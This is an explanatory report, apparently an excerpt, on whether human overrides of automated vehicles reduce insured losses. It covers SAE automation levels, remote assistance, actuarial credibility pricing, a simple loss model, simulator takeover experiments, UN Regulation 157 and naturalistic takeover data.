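# Human Intervention in Autonomous Systems and How Insurers Judge Whether It Reduces Risk

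## Human intervention and insured loss: the basic terms and a simple model

Human intervention, or override, in an autonomous system is an action by a person that replaces or changes what the system is doing. A driver who takes the wheel from a lane-keeping system intervenes, and so does an office worker who tells a stranded robotaxi that the object ahead is only an empty bag. Makers of automated cars, ships, aircraft and robots rely on such people to handle what their software cannot. Insurers pay for the accidents, so they need to know whether having a person who can step in makes accidents rarer or cheaper, and by how much.

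A person can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, but can also react too late, or cause a crash by stepping in when nothing was wrong. Motor insurers have always had a human driver to assess. In *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, a paper for an association of US mutual insurers, Odom (2025) describes underwriting (deciding which risks to accept and on what terms) as heavily focused on driver behaviour, accident history and traffic offences. Odom asks whether automation might now be allowing accidents that a human would have avoided. That is possible, but a fair count has to include the accidents that humans cause by intervening, and much depends on who the human is and how long that person has to act.

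### Who can intervene, and how quickly

The standard vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). The levels describe how the software and the person divide the work, not how good the system is.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout and corrects the system's errors. The system recognises only some hazards, so the driver may get no warning and must be ready to take over the whole task immediately. General Motors and Ford sell cars with such systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, remarks in passing in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising these systems is monotonous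 and that attention suffers.

A Level 3 system (conditional automation) drives without supervision in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, the system's signal that the human must resume control. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. The driver's takeover time, from the request to the first deliberate control input, has to fit within that time budget. SAE compares the request to a fire alarm, which people notice without watching it. Some faults trigger no request, however. The system may not monitor for a burst tyre or a broken suspension part, so the driver has to feel the fault and act, and the system has to give up control whenever the driver demands it.

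A Level 4 (high automation) system needs no human fallback. If something fails, it brings the vehicle to a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder. Anyone aboard is a passenger, even in the driver's seat. Designers may let that passenger take over, but SAE International's standard treats some takeovers as a hazard and allows the system to delay or refuse them to reduce crash risk. In one of its examples, vehicles are driving very close together in a high-speed convoy, and a human who suddenly took control might not cope, so the system may first steer the car out of the convoy.

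Two kinds of employee can still intervene in a Level 4 vehicle. The first is a safety driver, who sits at the wheel during testing or early service and watches the system much as a Level 2 driver would, ready to act immediately. The vehicle is still Level 4 because the level depends on its design, not its staffing, so an underwriter who reads "Level 4" on an application cannot tell whether anyone is at the wheel.

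The other employee is the remote assistant, who answers requests for help when a vehicle's software cannot determine how to proceed, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The software continues to drive. According to *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, its assistants respond when a vehicle's software sends a request rather than watching vehicles continuously, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

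Connection delays limit how quickly remote assistants can respond. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and those that answered gave average one-way delays of between 100 and 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds and nearly seven in 500. The assistant then still has to understand the scene, decide what to do, and send an answer back. A remote assistant can therefore free a stuck vehicle but will seldom be able to prevent an imminent collision.

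A few remote workers can move a vehicle as well as give advice. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that one US-based Waymo team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene, so the rate is not publicly known.

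All these roles describe what a design expects of a person, which may differ from what the person does. A driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the edition of the standard that SAE published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. By the same logic, a Level 3 fallback driver who has fallen asleep is still the fallback driver. An insurer therefore cannot infer from a person's role how well they perform it. Insurance writing also sometimes misstates the roles. Odom describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that will prompt the driver to take control if necessary, but under the SAE definition nobody has to answer such a prompt. An underwriter who relied on Odom's description could give a fleet credit for a backup driver it does not have.

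### How an insurer prices the risk

Insurers measure how much risk they have taken on in units of exposure. In home insurance, the unit is one house insured for one year; for automated vehicles, it is usually a mile or a million miles. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, defines the other basic terms. A claim is a demand for payment under a policy. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the loss cost, which is the expected claims cost per unit of exposure. In the book's example, 2,000,000 exposures produce 100,000 claims, a frequency of 5%. The claims cost $300 million in total, so the severity is $3,000 and the loss cost is 5% × $3,000 = $150.

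The premium adds claims-handling expenses, the insurer's other expenses and a profit margin to the loss cost. A human override mainly affects the loss cost. For vehicles, the most relevant claims fall under two covers, property damage liability and bodily injury liability, which pay when the insured driver or vehicle damages other people's property or injures them.

Insurers set prices by forecasting future claims, and Werner and Modlin stress that past claims matter only so far as they help with that forecast. Last year's claims are a decent guide to next year's when the drivers are human, because human drivers as a group change slowly, but software can change overnight. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that each new release immediately changes the insured risk, and that data from miles driven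 under the old version may be of little use in assessing the new one.

Claims are also rare, which makes estimates of their rate imprecise. Jang cites nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles, or 0.36 and 0.08 claims per million miles. If claims arrive at random around a steady underlying rate, as Jang and most others assume, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.68 per million miles for property damage. For bodily injury it is 0.01 to 0.29, a thirtyfold range. These intervals are narrow enough to show that a fleet differs from human drivers if the human rate is many times higher, but far too wide to detect a difference of a tenth of a claim per million miles.

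Actuaries deal with thin data through credibility. The principle, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Individual Risk Rating* (2001) has it, is that a customer's own record should affect its price only to the extent that the record is credible. In the classical version the insurer blends two rates:

estimate = Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × (group rate), where Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the customer's exposure. K increases with the random variation in a single customer's results and decreases as real differences between customers grow. More miles bring the weight Z closer to 1.

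Jang applied the formula to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator from about 116 million miles in four cities. Crash reports are a looser category than insurance claims. The formula gave Phoenix's own record, from 47 million miles, a weight of only 0.46. Austin's record, from 7 million miles, got a weight of 0.12, and the four-city rate got the remaining 0.88. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles and the four-city rate was 5.59, so the blended estimate for Austin was 6.12.

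Crash rates are even harder to estimate in a fleet's first months in a new city. Jang used a more elaborate model to simulate a launch in Miami, with zero, one or three crashes in the first million miles. The central estimates were 0.30, 0.75 and 2.13 crashes per million miles, respectively, so a difference of three crashes changed the estimate sevenfold. All three estimates look too low compared with the 5.59 recorded in the four real cities, so the simulation is more useful for showing this spread than for predicting the crash rate.

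### What an override adds and what it takes away

Three quantities are enough to describe the effect of a human on claim frequency. Let *f* be the rate of claims that the system would cause if nobody could intervene, *s* the share of those claims that the human prevents, and *u* the rate of new claims that interventions themselves cause. The human removes *f* × *s* claims and adds *u*, which leaves

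claim rate with a human = *f*(1 − *s*) + *u*

The human lowers the claim rate only if *u* is less than *f* × *s*.

Suppose a weak system would cause 2 claims per million miles on its own, and an alert supervisor prevents 70% of them but causes 0.1 by intervening. The rate falls from 2 to 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. A strong system might cause only 0.1 claims per million miles on its own. Its supervisor rarely sees anything go wrong, is less alert, and prevents only 40% of those claims, while interventions still cause 0.1. The rate rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.16. Even if this supervisor were as alert as the first and prevented 70%, the rate would still rise, to 0.13. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. With *s* at 0.7 and *u* at 0.1, the supervisor increases claims once *f* drops below 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14 claims per million miles.

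So the same override can reduce loss in one generation of a system and increase it in the next. Whether this happens in practice depends on *u*, the quantity with the least data. If *u* fell in proportion to *f*, because people stepped in less often as the system improved, human intervention might never increase loss overall. If people keep intervening out of habit or unease, *u* stays roughly the same while the benefit shrinks. Supervisors need not be bad drivers to produce a noticeable *u*. One who intervenes 1,000 times in a million miles and causes a claim once in 10,000 interventions has a *u* of 0.1. Remote staff also contribute to *u*. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, which is a warning even without a crash.

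The quantities also affect each other. A nervous supervisor who intervenes at every doubt will raise both *s* and *u*, and *f* depends partly on how people use the machine. Swiss Re's *On the emerging risks of automation*, an undated article from a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), lists two ways in which people and driving automation combine badly. Drivers may fail to react quickly and properly to warnings, which means a low *s* in the model. They may also grow overconfident because the car has the technology and use it where it works poorly, which raises *f*.

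Loss cost depends on the average cost of a claim as well as the number of claims, and the two can move differently. Suppose that the weak system's 2 claims per million miles cost $10,000 each on average, or $20,000 in all. Suppose too that the 1.4 claims the human prevents are mostly low-speed scrapes at $4,000 each, and that a claim caused by an intervention costs $10,000. The number of claims then falls by 65%, but the loss cost falls by only 23%, to $15,400. If the strong system's rare failures cost $50,000 each and a claim caused by an intervention again costs $10,000, adding the human raises the number of claims by 60% but lowers the loss cost by a fifth, from $5,000 to $4,000 per million miles. A driver who brakes too late to avoid a crash but halves the speed of impact does not raise *s*, but may still save the insurer a good deal of money.

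### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Published safety figures for automated vehicles compare different things, and only one of the comparisons measures the value of an override.

The most familiar comparison is between a system alone and a human alone. IIHS found that driverless Waymo vehicles in four US cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That restriction matters because around half of all human crashes go unreported, while until 2025 the companies had to log even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Two years earlier, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reviewed the literature and also found gaps in the attempts at like-for-like comparison. An insurer can use a figure like the IIHS one to judge what a driverless fleet might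 cost compared with ordinary cars. The driverless rate can also serve as *f* when the question is whether to put a person at the wheel, but because remote assistants already support these fleets, it can't show how much those assistants contribute.

Another comparison is between a human alone and a system with a human, as when an insurer compares cars that have partial automation with similar cars that lack it. The result mixes the effect of the software with the effect of the supervision. Suppose human drivers alone caused 4 claims per million miles. The strong system with its supervisor, at 0.16, would then look 96% safer than a human, and a fleet owner might well credit the supervisor with part of that improvement. But the system would have caused only 0.1 claims per million miles without the supervisor, so the supervisor raised the claim rate.

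Measuring the value of the override requires comparing the system alone with the same system plus a human. At Level 2 this is close to impossible on public roads, because the design depends on a driver and removing the driver would be irresponsible. At Level 4 it is possible in principle, since some companies run the same kind of vehicle with and without a safety driver. Both sets of miles would have to be driven in comparable conditions and with comparable software, but a company is likely to keep safety drivers in new cities and on untested software, and to remove them where the system already does well. The comparison would also need many miles. At the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), distinguishing a rate of 2 from a rate of 0.7 takes roughly 12 or 13 million miles in each condition, and distinguishing 0.1 from 0.16 takes more than 550 million.

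Reporting rules in the United States do not yet provide the data needed to compare crash rates with and without human supervision. No rule requires companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove, or whether a human was driving during those miles. IIHS identified 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024, of which 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, but there is no public mileage figure for its supervised operation.

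## Takeover experiments in simulators and on test tracks

Experiments come closer than public crash data to separating the human's contribution from the software's. In a driving simulator or on a closed test track, researchers can stage the same failure for every driver, decide how much warning each one gets, and record who avoids the crash. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring *s*, the share of would-be claims that the human prevents. Much of this research tests the concern, which predates automated cars, that people intervene poorly when a machine rarely needs them to.

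### Why attention fades as the machine improves

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate, which is usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at this kind of watching. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge drew on, which began in the 1940s, people looking for rare signals started to miss more of them within about half an hour. Operators also become worse at taking over, because their skills fade without practice, and they need those skills when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator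 training.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010), reviewed later laboratory work on complacency, the habit of checking a machine too rarely to catch its failures. They found it mainly where other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both experts and beginners show it, and practice alone does not remove it. In some of the experiments they reviewed, people missed more failures when the automation failed less often. This may be reasonable rather than lazy, because someone who has watched a system work correctly a thousand times has decent grounds for looking at something else and will rarely miss a failure by doing so.

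Boredom may also be harmful in itself. In *Drivers' Reactions to Automated Vehicles*, a lecture on why partially automated cars crash, Stanton argues that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, so a driver with nothing to do has less attention available when demand suddenly rises. Stanton calls it a catch-22 that designers take the driving away from drivers but then tell them to stay vigilant because they remain legally responsible.

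If attention works like this, better software lowers *f*, the rate of claims the system would cause alone, but also lowers *s*, the share of those claims the driver prevents. In the loss model, the weak system's driver cuts 2 claims per million miles to 0.6, leaving aside claims that interventions cause. If an update halves the system's failures and the driver relaxes, preventing only 30% of claims instead of 70%, the rate rises from 0.6 to 1 × 0.7 = 0.7.

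This effect has a limit. The driver who prevented 70% of claims can at worst prevent none, which multiplies the remaining claims by 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Software that improves by more than that factor will reduce claims however inattentive the driver becomes. Modest improvements are harder to judge when drivers used to supervise the system well. If the driver once prevented 90% of claims, the software has to improve more than tenfold before an insurer can be certain of a gain.

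### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 120 km/h (33 metres per second) while the person behind the wheel uses a tablet. The system reaches a situation it cannot handle and sounds a tone. The driver has to notice the tone, look up at the road, and put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals. They then have to work out what is wrong and where the other cars are, choose between braking and changing lane, begin the manoeuvre, and bring the car back to a steady course.

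The steps overlap, and some vary in length much more than others. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet into position hardly changed from one scenario to another. That part seems close to a reflex. Understanding and deciding take longer when the scene is complicated, so a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what to do.

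Under the international standard ISO 21959, takeover time runs from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers mark that start at the first visible sign that the driver is physically ready, such as putting a hand on the wheel or pressing a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, wait for the first deliberate control input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. An insurer should prefer the later moment, because a hand resting on the wheel does nothing to avoid a crash.

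Researchers also judge takeover quality, which is how well the driver handles the car after taking control. Measures include the hardest braking or swerving, the mirror checks, the smallest time to collision (how soon the car would hit the obstacle if nothing changed), and whether the car crashed. The review lists 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and finds no agreed way of combining them. The indicators can also conflict. For example, a driver who brakes hard may keep a safe time to collision with the obstacle ahead but be hit from behind.

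### Five seconds' warning or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues set the pattern for much of this field with a 2013 experiment, reported in *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. The drivers did a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes on average, the car in front swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane, and at the same moment a tone and a dashboard icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before reaching the wreck, and half had seven. Another group drove the same road manually and got no warning sound.

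With five seconds of warning, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With seven seconds, they were slower, first braking after 3.10 seconds and first steering after 3.65. They spent part of the extra time deciding and part on the manoeuvre, which they began farther from the wreck.

Their driving was rough in both cases. In the five-second group, peak acceleration from braking and swerving combined averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, compared with 2.9 for manual drivers who saw the wreck at the same distance. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8. Three drivers in the five-second group were so overwhelmed that they made needless full stops and swerves onto the hard shoulder. Most drivers in each group did not look over their shoulder before changing lane, so they could easily have hit a car in their blind spot while avoiding the wreck.

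After exclusions, the groups were small, with 15 and 13 drivers using automation and 5 and 8 driving manually. Peak acceleration did not differ by a statistically significant amount between five and seven seconds, but it did between automated and manual driving, which is the more useful finding. Two more seconds did not make up for the drivers having been absorbed in something else. Seven seconds became a common time budget in later experiments, although Gold and colleagues had shown that drivers still coped poorly with it.

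Drivers who are slow to take over matter more to an insurer than the average driver. A car at 120 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 69 metres to stop. With seven seconds' warning of a wreck ahead, a driver who stays in the lane can avoid it by braking within 4.9 seconds of the takeover request. One who brakes after five seconds hits it at about 24 km/h, and one who brakes after six hits it at about 87 km/h. The injury claims come from drivers in the last group, and an average takeover time of three seconds doesn't show how many of them there are.

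### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, with 520 averages from 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Both extremes reflect what the experimenters asked drivers to do. In one of the quickest experiments, drivers only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and they took an average of 0.87 seconds. The slowest group had a one-minute countdown.

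Zhang and colleagues then examined what makes drivers take over faster or slower. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and combined the two in a single statistical model. The three methods gave consistent results. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only a light or nothing. Age had no consistent effect, which may surprise insurers used to rating drivers by age.

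Individual drivers varied far more than these averages suggest. Each of the 520 values is the mean or median for a group, though later papers sometimes refer to them as 520 takeovers. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, warn in their training talk *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could have been much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Groups with a high mean also had a wide spread, so a condition that slows the typical driver probably also makes the slowest takeovers even longer.

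The best-known figure for the slowest takeovers comes from Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), which studied calm takeovers, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit, because most earlier work had studied emergencies. The 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, sometimes monitoring the system and sometimes reading, and a voice asked them to resume or give up control every 30 to 45 seconds. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were monitoring and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest takeover came from the monitoring condition, even though its median was lower; the slowest while reading took 21 seconds.

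The range soon reached insurers through the trade outlet Claims Journal (2017), among others, but it is easy to misread. The experimenters had told drivers to take control only when they felt it was safe, so a long time may reflect caution or a lack of hurry. The clock also stopped when the driver pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console, not when the driver first turned the wheel. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), which reports a companion experiment, gives a median of 3.08 seconds on a British motorway and 4.56 in the simulator. The different controls may explain some of that gap. The figure of 25.7 seconds therefore shows how long a willing driver may leave a request unanswered when nothing seems urgent, not how long a driver was unable to act.

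The researchers concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average. They also warned against using short warning times from emergency experiments. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson explains that a driver given only seven seconds may swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. That is acceptable if it avoids a crash, but on a clear road the rushed takeover creates a hazard. In the loss model, a badly timed request adds to *u*, the claims that interventions cause.

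### Whether more time helps

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time is partly a choice. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed earlier experiments in which the most common time budgets were three, four, six and seven seconds, with average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Going from three seconds to seven gave drivers four more seconds of warning but only about two more seconds to act after taking control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work should separate a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so.

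Liang and colleagues define the takeover buffer as the part of the time budget that remains after the driver has taken control. In the experiments they compared, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The average buffer under these recommendations was 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, drivers need more time to deal with the situation than to retake control.

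Giving drivers more time to take over may eventually stop helping, because they may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review proposes that results first improve and then slowly worsen as the time budget grows. This curve is still a hypothesis, and the review recommends experiments to measure it. Individual studies disagree about where the peak might lie. One found 10 seconds a good compromise between safety and efficiency, while older participants in another preferred 45 seconds to 15.

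No fixed time budget suits everyone, so some researchers want the car to set one for each takeover by predicting how long this driver will need in this traffic and adding a buffer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested part of the idea on 57 drivers, who each went through nine takeovers in a simulator at 100 km/h. The researchers varied the traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and the difficulty of a memory task the drivers did beforehand. In denser traffic, drivers came closer to a collision, braked harder, steered more sharply and felt more at risk. The memory task also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Results were best when the buffer was about five to six seconds.

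That last finding is weaker than it looks because every driver had the same seven-second time budget, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the takeover time. A driver with a buffer of five to six seconds had taken over within one or two. The experiment may have shown only that quick drivers do better, perhaps because they were more alert or skilled. It cannot show that a slow driver would do equally well with a few extra seconds. Testing that would require randomly assigning different time budgets to drivers with similar reaction times.

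An adaptive system also has to assess the driver's state before it sends the request. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, sensors in the wheel and pedals are well proven for this purpose, but gaze-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors are at an earlier stage. A system that misclassified an inattentive driver as alert would give that driver too little warning.

### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

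Regulators had to set a time budget without waiting for research to find the ideal one. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. These systems drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. After a takeover request, the system must keep driving. Within the first 4 seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.

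Ten seconds is more than three times the 2.72-second mean in the collection by Zhang and colleagues and well above the 6.1-second median for drivers who were reading, but some drivers take longer. A car travelling at 130 km/h that starts braking exactly 10 seconds after the request would come to rest 19 seconds after the request if it slowed at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the rule normally lets the system aim for. The slowest driver in the experiment by Eriksson and Stanton would not have taken over until almost seven seconds after the car had stopped. The stronger warnings would probably have roused that driver sooner, but an insurer should not assume that everyone will respond within the limit.

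Under this rule, a missed takeover request need not end in a crash. The car must brake or steer on its own to avoid an imminent collision, even while it waits for the driver, and must then bring itself to a stop if nobody takes over. In most of the experiments, by contrast, the time budget runs out when the car reaches a wreck. A car that meets the regulation may still be hit by following traffic if it cannot change lanes to reach a safer place and stops in its own lane. Takeover experiments do not normally count that kind of crash.

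After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds. It may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, and only has to aim for a safe handover. For an unexpected event such as a load falling from a lorry, the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, which may be less than 10 seconds before the car reaches it.

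Some of the other provisions fit the experimental evidence well. The car has to check that the driver is present and available, using signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. When a takeover request begins, any film or game on the car's built-in screens has to stop. A handheld phone keeps playing, though, and holding a device lengthens takeover time.

Regulation 157 may come to govern fewer new systems. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Governments have six months from the UN's notice to object to the resulting draft, which would become Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026). Under an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping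 systems approved under the new regulation.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and did nothing

These results apply mainly to cars that issue a takeover request, as happened before about 93% of the takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis. A Level 2 driver often gets no request, and has to notice that the car is about to make a mistake and then decide that it will not correct itself.

Trent Victor and colleagues staged this situation with real cars in "Automation Expectation Mismatch" (2018). Across three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect system. After 30 minutes without trouble, the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still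 crashed into the object while looking at it.

The researchers attributed this to the drivers' expectations, because the drivers saw the obstacle but did not realize they had to act. Fewer drivers crashed when other researchers later staged the same kind of event with a system that took full responsibility for the driving and issued a takeover request first. The request made it clear that the driver had to deal with the obstacle, which nothing in the earlier experiments had done.

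For this one hazard, *s* would be about 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.81. The result does not justify using the same value for other hazards. It is evidence against underwriters treating a steering-wheel sensor or a gaze camera as proof that somebody is supervising the car, because these drivers would have passed both checks right up to the impact.

### What an insurer can use

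The experiments are most useful for comparing one set of conditions with another. Other things being equal, *s* is likely to be lower when the driver is holding a phone or looking at a screen, when traffic is dense, when the takeover request is only visual, when the time budget is short, and when the driver has never had to take over before. An underwriter can ask a manufacturer or fleet operator about most of these conditions, for example whether the request includes sound and vibration, and whether new drivers practise takeovers before they might face one at motorway speed.

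Urgency shortens takeover time without making a crash less likely. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning acted faster than those given seven, but they had only about three seconds left when they acted, compared with about four for the other group. An insurer who ranked systems by takeover time alone would therefore prefer one that gave drivers less warning.

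These results are hard to turn into a claim rate. Because the researchers stage the hazard, the experiments don't measure *f*, how often a real car would meet one. They are also far too small to measure rare crashes. In the adaptive-budget experiment, 57 drivers made nine takeovers each, or 513 in all. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the true crash rate could still have been as high as about 0.6% per takeover. For a car that issued one request every 50 miles, that would allow for well over 100 crashes per million miles, a limit so high that it rules out almost nothing.

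The setting probably also makes drivers look better than they would in everyday use. Volunteers in a takeover experiment know that something will happen, and in several designs it happens every minute or so. The meta-analysis shows that even one earlier takeover makes people faster. An owner who has commuted for months without a serious request is in a very different state of mind. The vigilance research suggests it is a worse one, but a half-hour session can't measure how much worse. Simulators may instead make drivers look slower, because nobody can get hurt in one. In the comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, motorway drivers were quicker than simulator drivers, even though a safety driver sat beside them.

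The largest gap concerns *u*. Takeover experiments nearly always give the driver a reason to step in, such as a request or an obstacle, and then measure how well the driver does it. This design leaves out the driver who grabs the wheel from a car that was handling the situation well and hits a vehicle in the next lane.

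## Takeovers recorded in everyday driving

Recordings of everyday driving include drivers who take over when nothing is wrong, whom takeover experiments leave out. In a naturalistic study, researchers put cameras and data loggers in ordinary cars and record volunteers on their usual trips, without staging hazards. The equipment films the road, and sometimes the driver, and logs speed, steering, pedal use and whether the automation is on.

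Around 28% of newly registered vehicles worldwide had partial automation in 2024, according to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. One of the main programmes recording their use is the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study (MIT-AVT). In *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, its founders, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017), describe lending instrumented cars to some drivers for a month and following others in their own cars for more than a year.

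Researchers can rarely measure takeover time as experimenters define it in these recordings, because Level 2 drivers usually take over without a request to time from. They measure from the disengagement instead, and they have to guess why the driver took over. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work on 739 takeovers by 16 Tesla and Cadillac drivers in the MIT-AVT data. The analysts could sort these only roughly, because nobody had recorded the drivers' reasons.

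### Most takeovers are not rescues

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models to form the ADAS-TO dataset. Each takeover is recorded in a 20-second clip centred on the disengagement. In about 60% of the clips, the driver was about to turn, change lanes, or stop at a red light or stop sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these, along with a few hundred unclear cases, and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. The sorting involved some judgement, and when the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

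Even a takeover that looks dangerous may have an ordinary explanation. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), a paper on software that warns drivers, began with 285 apparently critical clips from the same collection. Two of its authors watched them all and dropped 64, or 22%, because the driver had not taken over mainly for safety. But some of the dropped clips showed the system reaching a known limit, and an insurer would want to keep those. Still, an insurer who counted every disengagement in a car's log as a failure that the driver caught would badly overstate *f*, the rate of claims the system would cause on its own.

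Takeovers are also very common. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 1,793 in 162 hours of driving by 150 volunteers, or 11 an hour. If those cars averaged 30 mph, that is about 370,000 takeovers per million miles. At that rate, one claim per million takeovers would add 0.37 claims per million miles, which is about equal to the entire property damage claim rate of Waymo's driverless cars in Jang's figures. The override would not be to blame for all such claims, since many takeovers lead into a turn or stop that the driver would have made anyway.

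Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict takeovers. They gave the models video of the road and cabin and data on the car's movements, but not the driver's control inputs. The models did little better than always guessing the average rate. The researchers attribute this to missing information rather than weak models, which is plausible because video can't record a driver's decision to take the next exit.

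### Who acts first

Most of the 6,206 reviewed takeovers involved braking or steering. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of those, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 2.5 metres. Such a short lead is weak evidence of foresight, because pressing the brake commonly switches the automation off, so the press has to come first.

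In the other third, the driver braked or steered at the moment of disengagement or afterwards. The driver may have cancelled the system with a button and then braked, or the system may have disengaged on its own and the driver had to react. The second case is much more worrying for an insurer, but the timing alone does not show which one happened.

### When the gap keeps closing

Time-to-collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20, the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is 4 seconds. After one second, it will have fallen to 3 seconds if neither vehicle changes speed.

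In 2,031 of the reviewed takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before, so the situation appeared to get worse after people took over. Across takeovers that involved braking, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

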